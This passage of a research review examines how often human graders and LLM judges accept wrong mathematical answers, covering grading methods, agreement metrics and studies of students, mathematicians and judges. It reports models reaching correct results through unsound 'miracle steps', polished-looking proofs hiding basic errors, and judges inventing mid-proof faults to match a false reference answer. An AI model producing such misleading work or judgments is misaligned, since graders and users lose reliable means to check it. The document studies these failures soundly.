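# Whether Human Graders and LLM Judges Detect Mathematical Errors in Fluent Model Answers

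## What it takes to check a worked mathematical answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually reply to a mathematical question with a worked answer, meaning a derivation, calculation or proof that shows its steps as well as its result. The grader who checks that answer may be a teacher, a hired expert, a journal referee or an LLM judge, which is another language model prompted or trained to grade the first one's work. Models write fluently even when the mathematics is wrong, so a wrong answer can have the same tidy layout and confident last line as a right one. Researchers study how often graders accept such answers, and whether the good presentation is the reason.

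Developers use these marks to rank models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and an LLM judge often does the scoring when the answers are free text. In *U-MATH*, Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's o3-mini to mark models' answers to 1,100 university problems. Marks are also used to train models. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for solutions that another model had scored well. Outside model development, teachers mark students' proofs, and journals depend on referees to catch mistakes before publication. Careful expert checking is expensive in all these settings, which makes LLM judges attractive.

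### One coefficient, checked three ways

Suppose a question asks for the power series of e^x cos x up to x^5. The right answer is

e^x cos x = 1 + x − x^3/3 − x^4/6 − x^5/30 + …

The coefficient of x^4 in e^x cos x comes from multiplying e^x = 1 + x + x^2/2 + x^3/6 + x^4/24 + … by cos x = 1 − x^2/2 + x^4/24 − …. Three products contribute to x^4: x^4/24 times 1, x^2/2 times −x^2/2, and 1 times x^4/24. Their coefficients add up to 1/24 − 1/4 + 1/24 = −1/6.

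An answer could overlook the last product, giving the x^4 coefficient as 1/24 − 1/4 = −5/24, and still go on to a correct x^5 term. It would look as finished as the right answer. The arithmetic on the faulty line is correct, so a reader who checks only the printed arithmetic would not notice that a term is missing.

The simplest way to find the mistake is to redo the products, listing every pair of powers that adds up to four. Another way is to use complex numbers. Since cos x is the real part of e^(ix), e^x cos x is the real part of e^((1+i)x), and its x^4 coefficient is the real part of (1+i)^4/4!. Since (1+i)^2 = 2i, (1+i)^4 = −4, and the coefficient is −4/24 = −1/6. A third way is to substitute a number. At x = 0.5, the function equals 1.44689. The correct series up to x^5 gives 1.44688, and the wrong one gives 1.44427.

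Redoing the products shows where the answer went wrong. The complex route shows which coefficient is wrong but not why. The numerical test shows only that something is wrong, and only if x is chosen sensibly. At x = 0.1, for example, the two series differ by x^4/24, or about 0.000004, and both sums round to 1.09965.

### Following, comparing, or going by impression

A grader assessing the −5/24 answer may follow each step, solve the problem independently and compare results, or judge the answer by its overall impression. Many graders combine these methods.

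Checking an answer step by step is slow. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and students judging short proofs. They explain that a line-by-line reader must notice whether each line needs a justification, work out which one the writer had in mind, and decide whether it holds. A grader who does this catches false claims anywhere in the answer, including those that don't affect the result. Omissions are harder to catch because no line is false. Answers to the wrong question are also harder, because every step can be correct, as in a flawless expansion of e^x sin x when the problem asked for something else.

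Even professional referees seldom read this way from start to finish. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for journal publishers. They said that referees go to the key places in a paper, where they expect difficulty, and look closely at whatever seems suspicious. Earlier interviews that Greiffenhagen reviews found that referees compared a paper's results with what they already knew and checked in detail mainly the results that surprised them.

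A grader can compare results without reading the argument. One who has worked out −1/6 will reject −5/24 at a glance. The grader must still recognize equivalent forms, since Chernyshev and colleagues point out that even 0.5x may appear as x/2 or 9x/18. The grader may also make the same mistake as the answer. But the main weakness of this method is that it misses wrong steps that lead to the right result. Suppose the writer of an answer guesses that each coefficient is half the one before. This gives −1/6 from −1/3, which happens to be correct at x^4, but it would give −1/12 at x^5, where the correct value is −1/30. If the question asked only for the x^4 coefficient, a grader who compares results would pass the answer.

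Mang and colleagues collected solutions from a small model that reached the correct answer by unsound reasoning, and sorted them into six types. Some solutions test a few values and declare a general rule. Some contain an error that doesn't affect the final answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when only |x| matters. Some divide by x without checking that x is not zero. Some assume that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the right answer. Some rely on a numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In the last type, the "miracle step" that gave the paper its title, the correct expression appears without following from the earlier work. Larger models also produced unsound solutions. On 32 problems, the researchers counted 4 out of 29 from GPT-5 and 12 out of 25 from o4-mini, both 2025 models. They had picked problems that the small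 model solved only by unsound reasoning, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tests how much LLM judges rely on comparing final answers with the correct one. Eight LLM judges marked 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions, once without the correct answer and once with it. Of these solutions, 83 had a wrong final answer, 24 had a right final answer but a false step, and 130 were sound. Having the correct answer raised the share of solutions with a wrong final answer that the judges flagged by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with a right final answer but a false step, the share flagged changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3), so there was no sign that the judges checked the argument any better.

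There were only 24 of these errors, and most were minor. Two undermined the argument for the final answer. In one of those two cases, the solution had to count the eigenvalues below 14 and treated two different ones as identical. Their values are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right. The other 22 errors were in abandoned attempts, side remarks, or calculations whose exact value did not matter. Whether a grader should fail an answer for those errors depends on what the mark is for.

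A judge's written comments do not establish whether it checked the working line by line or compared the final answer with the one it was given. In a further test, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven judges sound solutions together with a false answer labelled as correct. The judges flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they had the true answer. In 165 of the 199 new flags, they blamed a step in the middle of the working, although there was no error there by the researchers' own standard. These comments looked like the result of line-by-line checking, even though only the supplied answer had changed.

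The remaining way to check an answer is by overall impression. In the respectable form of this, which Inglis and Alcock call "zooming out", following earlier work on how mathematicians read, the reader asks whether the main steps of an argument fit together to prove the theorem and leaves the details for later. In the weaker form, the grader responds to notation, length and tone. A grader relying on impression can catch an answer that stops partway or makes no sense, but will miss any mistake that doesn't change how the answer looks, such as the dropped product. The grader can also mark down a correct answer because it is clumsy.

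Overall impressions also combine different qualities, so a single mark can depend on which quality the grader has in mind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate each model reply separately for correctness and helpfulness, both from 0 to 6. The two ratings mostly rose together, but one GPT-4 reply got 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, and 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and named the theorem it needed.

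LLM judges seem to do better when the checking is split into parts. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single judge that gave an overall verdict agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. A set of five judges, one for the final answer and four for particular kinds of faulty step, reached an F1 score of 0.93. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge catches most of its targets and raises few false alarms. The five judges also had more specific instructions and used more computation, so the gain may not come entirely from splitting the task.

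### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Graders usually have a reference solution, a marking scheme, or both. A reference solution is a known correct solution for comparison, and a marking scheme, or rubric, lists what earns or loses points on a given problem. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested LLM judges with both aids and with neither, on problems from the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). A judge with neither has to solve the problem as well as grade the attempt. On average, judges' grades were closer to the experts' with the aids, but some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with them.

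Marking schemes and reference answers can both mislead. A scheme for the series problem might allot one point for the two separate series, one for finding the three products and one for the sum. A grader who applied it literally would give almost no credit to a solution that used complex numbers. To prevent this, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, told their expert graders to give full credit for any complete proof, whatever its method. Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged the supplied answer incorrect or unphysical for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

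Human graders in large studies work in much the same way. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, each grader saw the problem, the anonymous proof and a reference solution if there was one. The grader labelled the proof correct or incorrect and explained why. Graders could also abstain, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs.

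### Measuring a grader

To score a grader, someone has to know which answers are right. This usually requires other experts, and experts disagree. Yeadon and colleagues labelled their solutions twice, once with physicists and once with a debate between LLMs. The two sets of labels agreed on the final answer in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was any error in 79.3%. Where both sets included a first false step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time.

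Planting an error in a correct solution avoids part of this problem, because the experimenter knows exactly where the mistake is. Ospanov and colleagues made 48 USAMO solutions this way, choosing each mistake so that the solution would lose specific points under the marking scheme. Yeadon and colleagues object that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

Two rates describe a grader who passes or fails answers. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the grader fails. Papers use conflicting names for these grading errors. Gonzalez and colleagues call false acceptances "false positives" because they treat a pass as the positive outcome. Yeadon and colleagues treat an error as the positive outcome, so they call a flawed solution that the grader passes a "false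 negative". Mang and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a correct result reached through unsound steps.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of how well a grader detects errors when most answers are correct. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a grader who passes all 100 is right 80 times but detects no errors. Another grader who fails 16 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 20 of the 80 correct ones, is right only 76 times.

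| Measure | Passes everything | Fails 16 of 20 wrong and 20 of 80 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77.5% |

Scoring graders by accuracy favors one who does no checking. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers passed and the share of wrong answers failed. It gives that grader 50%, no better than a coin toss. It also gives a low score to a grader who flags nearly everything. One judge in the physics study, a version of DeepSeek, flagged 94.5% of all solutions. It ranked first on errors caught, at 97% of the flawed solutions, but passed only 8% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52.5%.

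Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to prefer the measure. Let x be the true share of correct answers from some model. The pass rate that a judge reports is then

(1 − false rejection rate) · x + (false acceptance rate) · (1 − x).

A judge that rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones gives a 73% pass rate to a model that is right 60% of the time, and 84% to a model that is right 80% of the time. Both pass rates overstate the models' accuracy, and the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 11. In general, the true gap is multiplied by one minus the sum of the judge's two error rates (here 0.55), which equals twice its balanced accuracy minus one. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

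Balanced accuracy still doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Chernyshev and colleagues found that two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Math 72B, had similar balanced accuracy, at about 76% and 74%. But Claude accepted 10.5% of wrong answers and rejected 37.5% of correct ones, while Qwen accepted 33.2% and rejected 19.1%. A teacher and a benchmark builder might reasonably prefer different models.

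Evaluators can partly choose the balance between false acceptances and false rejections. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, combined the verdicts of three LLM judges in several ways. Precision was highest when a proof passed only if all three judges passed it. Humans had also passed 85.5% of the proofs accepted under this rule. A majority vote accepted more of the good proofs (91.2%), for a false rejection rate of 8.8%. High precision does not necessarily mean a low false acceptance rate, because precision also rises when a larger share of the submitted answers are good.

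Marks on a points scale call for another measure, and the common one is quadratic weighted kappa. It is defined as

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij).

Here O_ij is the number of answers to which one grader gave i points and the other gave j. E_ij is the number expected if each grader's overall distribution of marks stayed the same but the two graders' marks were independent. The weight w_ij is the squared difference between the two marks, divided by its largest possible value. On the 0 to 7 scale used in mathematical olympiads, a one-point disagreement has weight 1/49 and a three-point disagreement has weight 9/49. Perfect agreement gives a value of 1. A grader who gives every answer 4 points gets exactly 0, however close 4 is to the average mark.

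Ospanov and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.70 as acceptable for automated scoring in education, and their two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Kappa does not show whether a grader is too generous or too harsh. Collot and colleagues also note that agreement measures of this family can fall towards zero when one kind of answer is rare, even if the grader handles that kind well. These measures also compare a grader with another grader, who may be wrong.

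Some studies report only how often an answer got a top mark, meaning either the highest score on a correctness scale or a score above a pass threshold. Gonzalez and colleagues set that threshold at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 so that a proof with small gaps in exposition still passes.

### Missing an error and being swayed by wording

If a grader passes the −5/24 answer, the checking failed, but we can't tell why from the pass alone. The grader may have trusted the tidy layout, skipped the line, expanded the product independently and dropped the same term, or never learned how to multiply series. In the last three cases, a badly written version of the answer would have passed too. A high false acceptance rate is therefore evidence that graders miss errors, but not, by itself, that polish makes them do so.

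To show that polish is the cause, an experimenter has to change the wording and keep the mathematics fixed. For example, the experimenter could write the −5/24 answer twice, once in full sentences with headings and neat formulas and once as bare lines of algebra in the same order, and give the two versions to comparable groups of graders. The wording made a difference if clearly more graders pass the fluent version, but not if both versions pass at the same rate, even a rate of 90%.

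The correct answer should go through the same test. If fluent writing raises the pass rate by ten points for both the wrong answer and the right one, graders have become more generous to good prose, but their balanced accuracy is unchanged and they tell right from wrong as well as before. If the pass rate rises only for the wrong answer, fluency is making the error harder to detect. The rewriting also needs care, because a fuller version can change more than the style. It may supply a justification that the terse one lacked, or set out the three products so clearly that the missing one stands out.

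The physics study includes an experiment of this form, but it tests a different influence. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong final answers and changed only the reference, replacing the true answer with each solution's own wrong one, still labelled as correct. The judges flagged the solutions 66 points less often, and because nothing else had changed, the false reference caused the drop.

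Comparisons between different answers cannot show that fluent wording itself causes graders to miss errors. Fluent answers may come from stronger models, whose remaining mistakes may be subtler, so graders could miss more errors in these answers because the errors are harder to find.

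## How often human graders accept wrong answers

### Students with a chatbot's answer in front of them

In a 2023 experiment, 39 students with a background in physics worked through a set of exercises, 27 with ChatGPT and 12 with a search engine. In the ChatGPT group, nearly half of all solutions were wrong ones that the students believed were right. The false acceptance rate was at least as high, because it is a share of only the wrong solutions. ChatGPT was much weaker in 2023 than the models people use now, and the students were trying to finish exercises rather than grade anything. They used copy and paste to query ChatGPT in 42% of cases, compared with 4% for the search engine.

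*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school on eight puzzles from Kangaroo, a mathematics competition, written for seventh and eighth graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers chose four right answers and four wrong ones that looked trustworthy at first. Students decided whether to use each answer, and if they rejected it, they chose from four other options.

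The students adopted the wrong answer in 75 of 144 cases (52.1%) and rejected 28.5% of the correct answers. Their balanced accuracy was about 60%, not far above chance.

Students who rejected a wrong answer had not necessarily found the mistake. Only 22 of the 69 refusals led to the right answer, and blind guessing among four options would have produced about 17. On two of the puzzles, 19 of the 34 refusals led to the right answer, but on the other two only 3 of 35 did. Yet students adopted the wrong answer at similar rates on all four puzzles, between 47% and 58%.

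Before the puzzles, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading a lesson on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. Students who had the lesson adopted 48.7% of wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they rejected 36.8% of correct answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. Their balanced accuracy was lower, at 57% against 62.5%. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

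Students who took longer to decide also accepted fewer wrong answers (a correlation of −0.41) and rejected more correct ones (0.35). The groups were small, and Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with other AI systems in which a brief text did reduce acceptance of bad advice, so a different lesson might work better.

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, got a very different result. They showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism, and asked whether each was correct. Each solution chose an option in a multiple-choice question and gave a brief reason. Two students accepted the wrong mechanics solution and four accepted the wrong electricity solution, so the false acceptance rate was 6 out of 76, or 7.9%. The false rejection rate was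 higher, at 16 out of 76, or 21.1%. (One sentence in the paper's results section states this comparison the wrong way round, but the counts leave no doubt.)

| Graders | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school students, general introduction only | 55.9% | 19.1% | 62.5% |
| High-school students, lesson on AI | 48.7% | 36.8% | 57.2% |
| Engineering students | 7.9% | 21.1% | 85.5% |

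### Why the rates are so far apart

The gap between the high-school students' 52% and the engineering students' 8% is too large to be due to which students happened to take part. The 95% intervals are roughly 42% to 62% for the high-school students and 4% to 16% for the engineering students. These intervals don't account for the choice of questions. Puppart and Aru used four wrong answers and Deutsch and Oca used two, and a different two might have given the engineering students a quite different rate.

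The studies also used different kinds of questions. Deutsch and Oca took theirs from two standard tests of basic physics concepts, and every student had taken or was taking a course in at least one of the two subjects tested. A student who knows that the answer is B can reject a solution that picks C without reading its reasoning. The Kangaroo puzzles need no advanced mathematics, but students don't learn the answers in class, so they have to solve each puzzle before they have an answer to compare with the solution's.

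The two groups also differed in how much work it took to reject an answer. The high-school students were solving puzzles with help, and if they rejected the help, they had to solve the puzzle themselves. A right answer earned them nothing extra, since the researchers drew the prizes by lottery among all participants. The engineering students' task was to judge answers, and rejecting one took no more work than accepting it.

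The engineering students also knew that some solutions might be wrong. Before seeing any, they answered a survey question about how confident they were at detecting AI hallucinations (confident but false output). Puppart and Aru, by contrast, told their students that the study was about motivation. Expecting errors could explain why the engineering students rejected correct solutions more often than they accepted wrong ones. However, 12 of their 16 false rejections came from a single question, which may have been hard. A warning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the Estonian lesson was in effect a long warning and was associated with a drop of only seven points in false acceptances.

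None of these explanations has been tested separately. The most likely interpretation is that people accept many wrong answers when they want a result they can't easily get themselves, and far fewer when asked to judge familiar material. Neither study varied how well the answers were written, so neither measured how much fluency contributed.

The engineering students' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. They were highly confident in most of their verdicts, including several of the six false acceptances. Accuracy tended to be lower among students who used AI more often (a correlation of −0.36). Frequent use may lead students to trust AI more, or students who find physics difficult may use AI more.

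### Helpful and correct

In ordinary use, people talk to a model and care about more than whether each reply is correct. Collins and colleagues studied this by asking participants, ranging from undergraduates to professors of mathematics, to prove undergraduate theorems with help from OpenAI's InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The participants did not know which model they were talking to. The researchers collected 261 exchanges with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness.

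Correctness and helpfulness ratings tended to rise together for all three models, with exceptions in both directions. Besides the flawed but useful reply described earlier, some replies got the full 6 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, for instance because they were far too wordy. So at least some participants could judge the two qualities separately, and some lowered a reply's helpfulness rating for its style without changing their view of the mathematics.

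The overall correlation is harder to interpret. Correct replies are more useful, so it could arise even if the raters made no mistakes. A reader who likes a reply may also check it less and give it a higher mark for correctness. The ratings can't separate these explanations, because the correctness mark was the participant's opinion. For the same reason, they can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

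Participants tended to end a conversation when both ratings were above 4 or both were below 2. A reader who thinks a wrong reply is correct and useful is therefore likely to stop without asking a follow-up question that might have exposed the error.

### Reading proofs without a chatbot

Researchers in mathematics education measured how often people accept wrong proofs long before chatbots existed. In the eye-tracking experiment introduced earlier, Inglis and Alcock showed six short proofs to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians, with no time limit. Three of the proofs had clear mistakes. The students accepted these in 28 of 54 judgments (52%), and the mathematicians in 0 of 36.

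Two of the flawed proofs concern the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Eleven of the 18 students accepted the one that starts from n = 3m, which is what it is supposed to prove. Nine accepted the other, which writes n² as (3n + 1)², expands this into a multiple of 3 plus 1, and then concludes that n² is divisible by 3.

The third flawed proof is meant to show that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1. It starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes. Multiplying them together and adding 4 gives a number a that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and none of those primes divides a. The proof then relies on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 but its only prime factor is 3. The rest of the argument is sound, so a reader has to question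 that one claim to find the error. Eight students accepted the proof, and all 12 mathematicians rejected it.

Half the students accepted the (3n + 1)² argument even though it is clumsy and its conclusion contradicts the line before it, so polished writing cannot explain why they missed the error.

Haste does not explain the students' results either, since the two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time. They spent about equally long on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words between formulas, which carry most of the logic. Students spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighboring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a sign that the mathematicians were working out why one line should follow from the last.

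Earlier studies found that students and teachers also accept flawed proofs. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) reviews several of these experiments. Annie and John Selden gave eight undergraduates four arguments for the theorem about n² and 3, which Inglis and Alcock later reused. The students did no better than chance at first, but improved when the interviewer's questions made them reconsider. In another experiment, Alcock and Weber showed 13 mathematics students a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two for a sound mathematical reason. As with the Kangaroo puzzles, counting rejections overstated how well the students found errors.

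Some of this work suggests that presentation affects which proofs people accept. Martin and Harel found that trainee elementary teachers often judged a proof by its form, accepting flawed arguments in the traditional two-column layout and rejecting valid ones written in paragraphs. Inglis and Alcock describe a study by Healy and Hoyles in which school students expected teachers to give algebraic arguments the best marks, even when the algebra was nonsense. Readers who can't follow an argument seem to judge it by whether it looks like the proofs they have seen.

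### How mathematicians check a step

In Weber's own experiment, eight research mathematicians thought aloud while judging up to eight arguments in number theory. Four were the arguments about n² and 3, which Weber presented as students' work, and four were harder ones of the kind that might go to an expository journal. Seven of the eight began by identifying the structure of the argument, such as proof by contradiction or by cases, and checking that its assumptions fit that structure. They then went through it line by line. One of them rejected the n = 3m proof at the second line because it assumed the conclusion.

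The line-by-line stage was less thorough than it sounds. Counting each reader separately, the mathematicians met 225 assertions that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20, and could not decide about 6. They hesitated over the other 77 and then found a reason to go on. The reason was a small proof of their own in 15 cases, an informal argument that would not count as a proof in 33, and examples alone in 19. The remaining 10 cases fitted no category.

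One mathematician had to judge the claim that 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. The mathematician tried a = 2, got 10, which leaves remainder 2, and moved on. The claim is true, because 3^a is a power of 9 when a is even, and every power of 9 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. But checking only a = 2 would also have passed the false claim that 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 10 on division by 16 whenever a is even. That claim fails at a = 4, where 3^a + 1 is 82, which leaves remainder 2.

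Experts are often justified in accepting a step at once. They may recognize it as a standard fact, and nobody could read mathematics while proving every line. But their verdicts therefore rest partly on judgments about which lines need attention, and a mistake is most likely to be missed in a line that looks routine.

Experts also disagree, though often for reasons other than missed errors. Weber's eight participants struggled with a five-line proof that goes from "n times n is a multiple of 3" straight to "n is a multiple of 3". The step is true because 3 is prime, but the proof doesn't mention that. Five called it invalid, all with reservations. They did not know whether the student who wrote it was allowed to assume the theorem about primes. Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians split 5 to 7 on the same argument, and 6 to 6 on a calculus proof that left its definitions unclear.

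Larger samples show that how much mathematicians disagree depends on the kind of proof. For *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) summarize an experiment by Weber and Czocher in which nearly 100 mathematicians judged five arguments. Of these mathematicians, 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer, and 39% accepted a purely visual one. Over 98% agreed with one another on the other three, which were two textbook proofs and an argument from examples alone.

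Research mathematicians almost never accept short proofs that contain a clear mistake, but the evidence is thin, since 0 false acceptances out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of several percent. The readers also knew that their job was to judge the proofs, which were only a few lines long. Model-written proofs are usually longer and harder.

### Experts grading model-written proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* is the largest test in this report of experts grading model-written proofs, with 5,062 proofs by six models. The 13 graders had either competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. Four experienced graders first marked about 300 proofs as a trial, and the organizers used their feedback to write down how many omissions and small slips a correct proof could contain. Graders could abstain if a proof was outside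 their expertise or too convoluted to follow. A coordinator reviewed disagreements throughout.

Two people graded about 10% of the model-written proofs in the corpus, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Ospanov and colleagues quote 90.4% as the level of agreement in mathematics competitions with pass-or-fail marking. Because this matches the corpus figure for model-written proofs, it should not be used as a benchmark for how consistently juries mark human contestants.

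The corpus's researchers turn this agreement into an error rate. If each grader is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, then two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p of about 5%. This treats wrongly passing a proof and wrongly failing one as equally likely. But most of the disagreements turned out to come from errors in the proof that one grader had overlooked, which suggests that false acceptances were the bigger problem. If graders never failed a sound proof, the whole 9.6% disagreement would come from wrong proofs that one person passed and the other failed. Graders labeled 57% of the corpus incorrect, so the false acceptance rate would be about 0.096/(2 × 0.57), or 8%.

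Both estimates assume that graders miss errors independently, and agreement can be misleading if they don't. When proofs are marked pass or fail, every disagreement means that exactly one of the two graders is wrong. The average error rate is therefore half the 9.6% disagreement rate, or 4.8%, plus the share of proofs on which both graders are wrong. That share is about 0.3% if graders miss errors independently, but it could be much larger if some errors are so well hidden that almost any grader would miss them. If it were 5%, the graders would be wrong on nearly 10% of proofs on average and would still agree on 90.4%. Grading more proofs twice would not reveal this. It would take another way of finding the errors, such as planting them or having a computer check the proofs.

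After several hundred proofs, the organizers began giving graders a summary of each proof by o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model that had also written 1,615 of the proofs. The summaries pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. Graders reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors, but their accuracy was not measured separately. To test for bias, the researchers compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the human ones before and after the change. They found no significant difference, so the summaries probably did not bias graders strongly towards the model's opinion. Two graders could still have overlooked the same error because the summary had not mentioned it.

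Experts agree less closely when they grade on a points scale. In Ospanov and colleagues' comparison, two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the 48 olympiad solutions and were within one point of each other on 85% (weighted kappa 0.76). They were two or more points apart on about seven solutions. On 50 further solutions, with errors added by a model, two experts gave identical marks only 51% of the time but were never more than a point apart (kappa 0.78). The kappas are almost the same even though the largest disagreements were bigger on the first set, so kappa alone gives little idea of how large the disagreements are.

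Mathematicians can disagree even on whether a research-level proof is correct. In *RMA*, a paper on a system of AI agents for research mathematics, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians judge 56 proofs from six systems. The proofs were for ten problems from First Proof, a collection of research questions set by experts. At least three mathematicians judged each proof without knowing which system had written it. A proof counted as correct or incorrect only if they all agreed, and otherwise as inconclusive. Seven of the proofs were inconclusive.

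Six of those seven were among the 26 proofs from the three strongest systems. The experts unanimously accepted three proofs from one of these systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2R, unanimously rejected three and split on four. They unanimously rejected 29 of the 30 proofs from the three weaker systems. The numbers are small, and requiring three or more people to agree produces more splits than comparing two. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that experts reject bad proofs easily and have most trouble with proofs that are nearly right. High agreement on a set of mostly poor proofs is therefore weak evidence of how the same graders would do on better ones.

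### The smell of a proof

In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) argue that experts decide where to focus in a long paper partly by "smell", an early and perhaps unconscious impression of whether an argument is convincing. This impression forms well before they have checked the individual steps. Klowden and Tao borrow the term from programmers, who talk about code that smells wrong.

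Judging a proof by its smell has worked, on their account, because mathematicians with good intuition usually produce arguments that are largely right, with repairable errors, while those without it tend to leave other visible signs of trouble. A proof also smells good when it makes clear which part is hard, what is new and what is routine. A single sign error can ruin a long calculation, but the proof is more likely to be repairable if its strategy is clear and resembles others that have succeeded.

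Klowden and Tao think that mathematicians already rely on this sense too much. In some fields papers often run past a hundred pages, and referees do not always check every line unless the result is important. A proof's appearance is a weaker sign of correctness when a language model wrote it, because developers train these models to produce text that resembles correct human proofs. Their mathematics can look "superficially flawless" and still contain a basic mistake, such as the paper's example of an assertion that all odd numbers are prime.

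They also warn of "odorless" proofs, which may even pass a formal check by computer but give the reader little insight. An odorless proof can be entirely correct, so this worry is separate from the danger that a grader will accept a wrong proof because it seems like a good one.

Klowden and Tao base this argument on experience, not an experiment, but some evidence on model-written proofs supports it. The corpus's researchers found that only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of the 114 came from one model, o3. Graders therefore rarely had such a clear warning that a solution was wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a related fault in research-level proofs, which can seem complete even though a key lemma, an intermediate result that the argument needs, is unproved.

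Eye-tracking evidence suggests that experts rely on first impressions less than they think. Several of Weber's mathematicians said they read through a proof for the general idea before going back to the details. But when Inglis and Alcock tracked mathematicians' eyes, the mathematicians spent, on average, half their reading time on a proof before first looking at its last line. A reader who skimmed first would have reached it much sooner. Those proofs were very short, but Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, repeated the test with whole research papers and again found no sign of skimming.

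A reader can go through the lines in order and still examine only a few, relying on a sense that something looks wrong. The mathematicians in Weber's study accepted more than half of the assertions on sight, and the referees in Greiffenhagen's interviews went to the places that looked difficult or suspicious. Both habits work well when mistakes tend to leave visible signs. If a model writes a false step as confidently as a true one, the reader has one less reason to stop there.

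A mathematician reading a fluent proof can still check which step resolves the main difficulty, whether the proof uses all the theorem's assumptions, and whether the result fits known examples. A reader who looks for where the first flawed proof about n² uses the fact that n² is a multiple of 3 will find that it assumes n is a multiple of 3 instead. Experts who check the content this way should be misled less by polished writing than readers who rely on layout and notation.

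None of these studies tested the same experts on human-written and model-written proofs with the same errors. The mathematicians who rejected every clearly flawed proof were reading a few lines of elementary mathematics, while the corpus's graders, who may have passed about 8% of wrong proofs, were reading models' solutions to competition problems. Because the proofs differ in length and difficulty as well as authorship, the higher acceptance rate cannot be attributed to model-written proofs lacking the signs that usually alert experts to an error.

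## How LLM judges' marks compare with experts' marks

To test an LLM judge on real answers, researchers collect solutions that models have written, have both experts and the judge grade them, and compare the marks. The mistakes in such a test are ones that models actually made, but nobody knows beforehand where they are, so researchers have to treat the experts' marks as correct. If the experts overlook an error and the judge finds it, the judge's mark counts as wrong.

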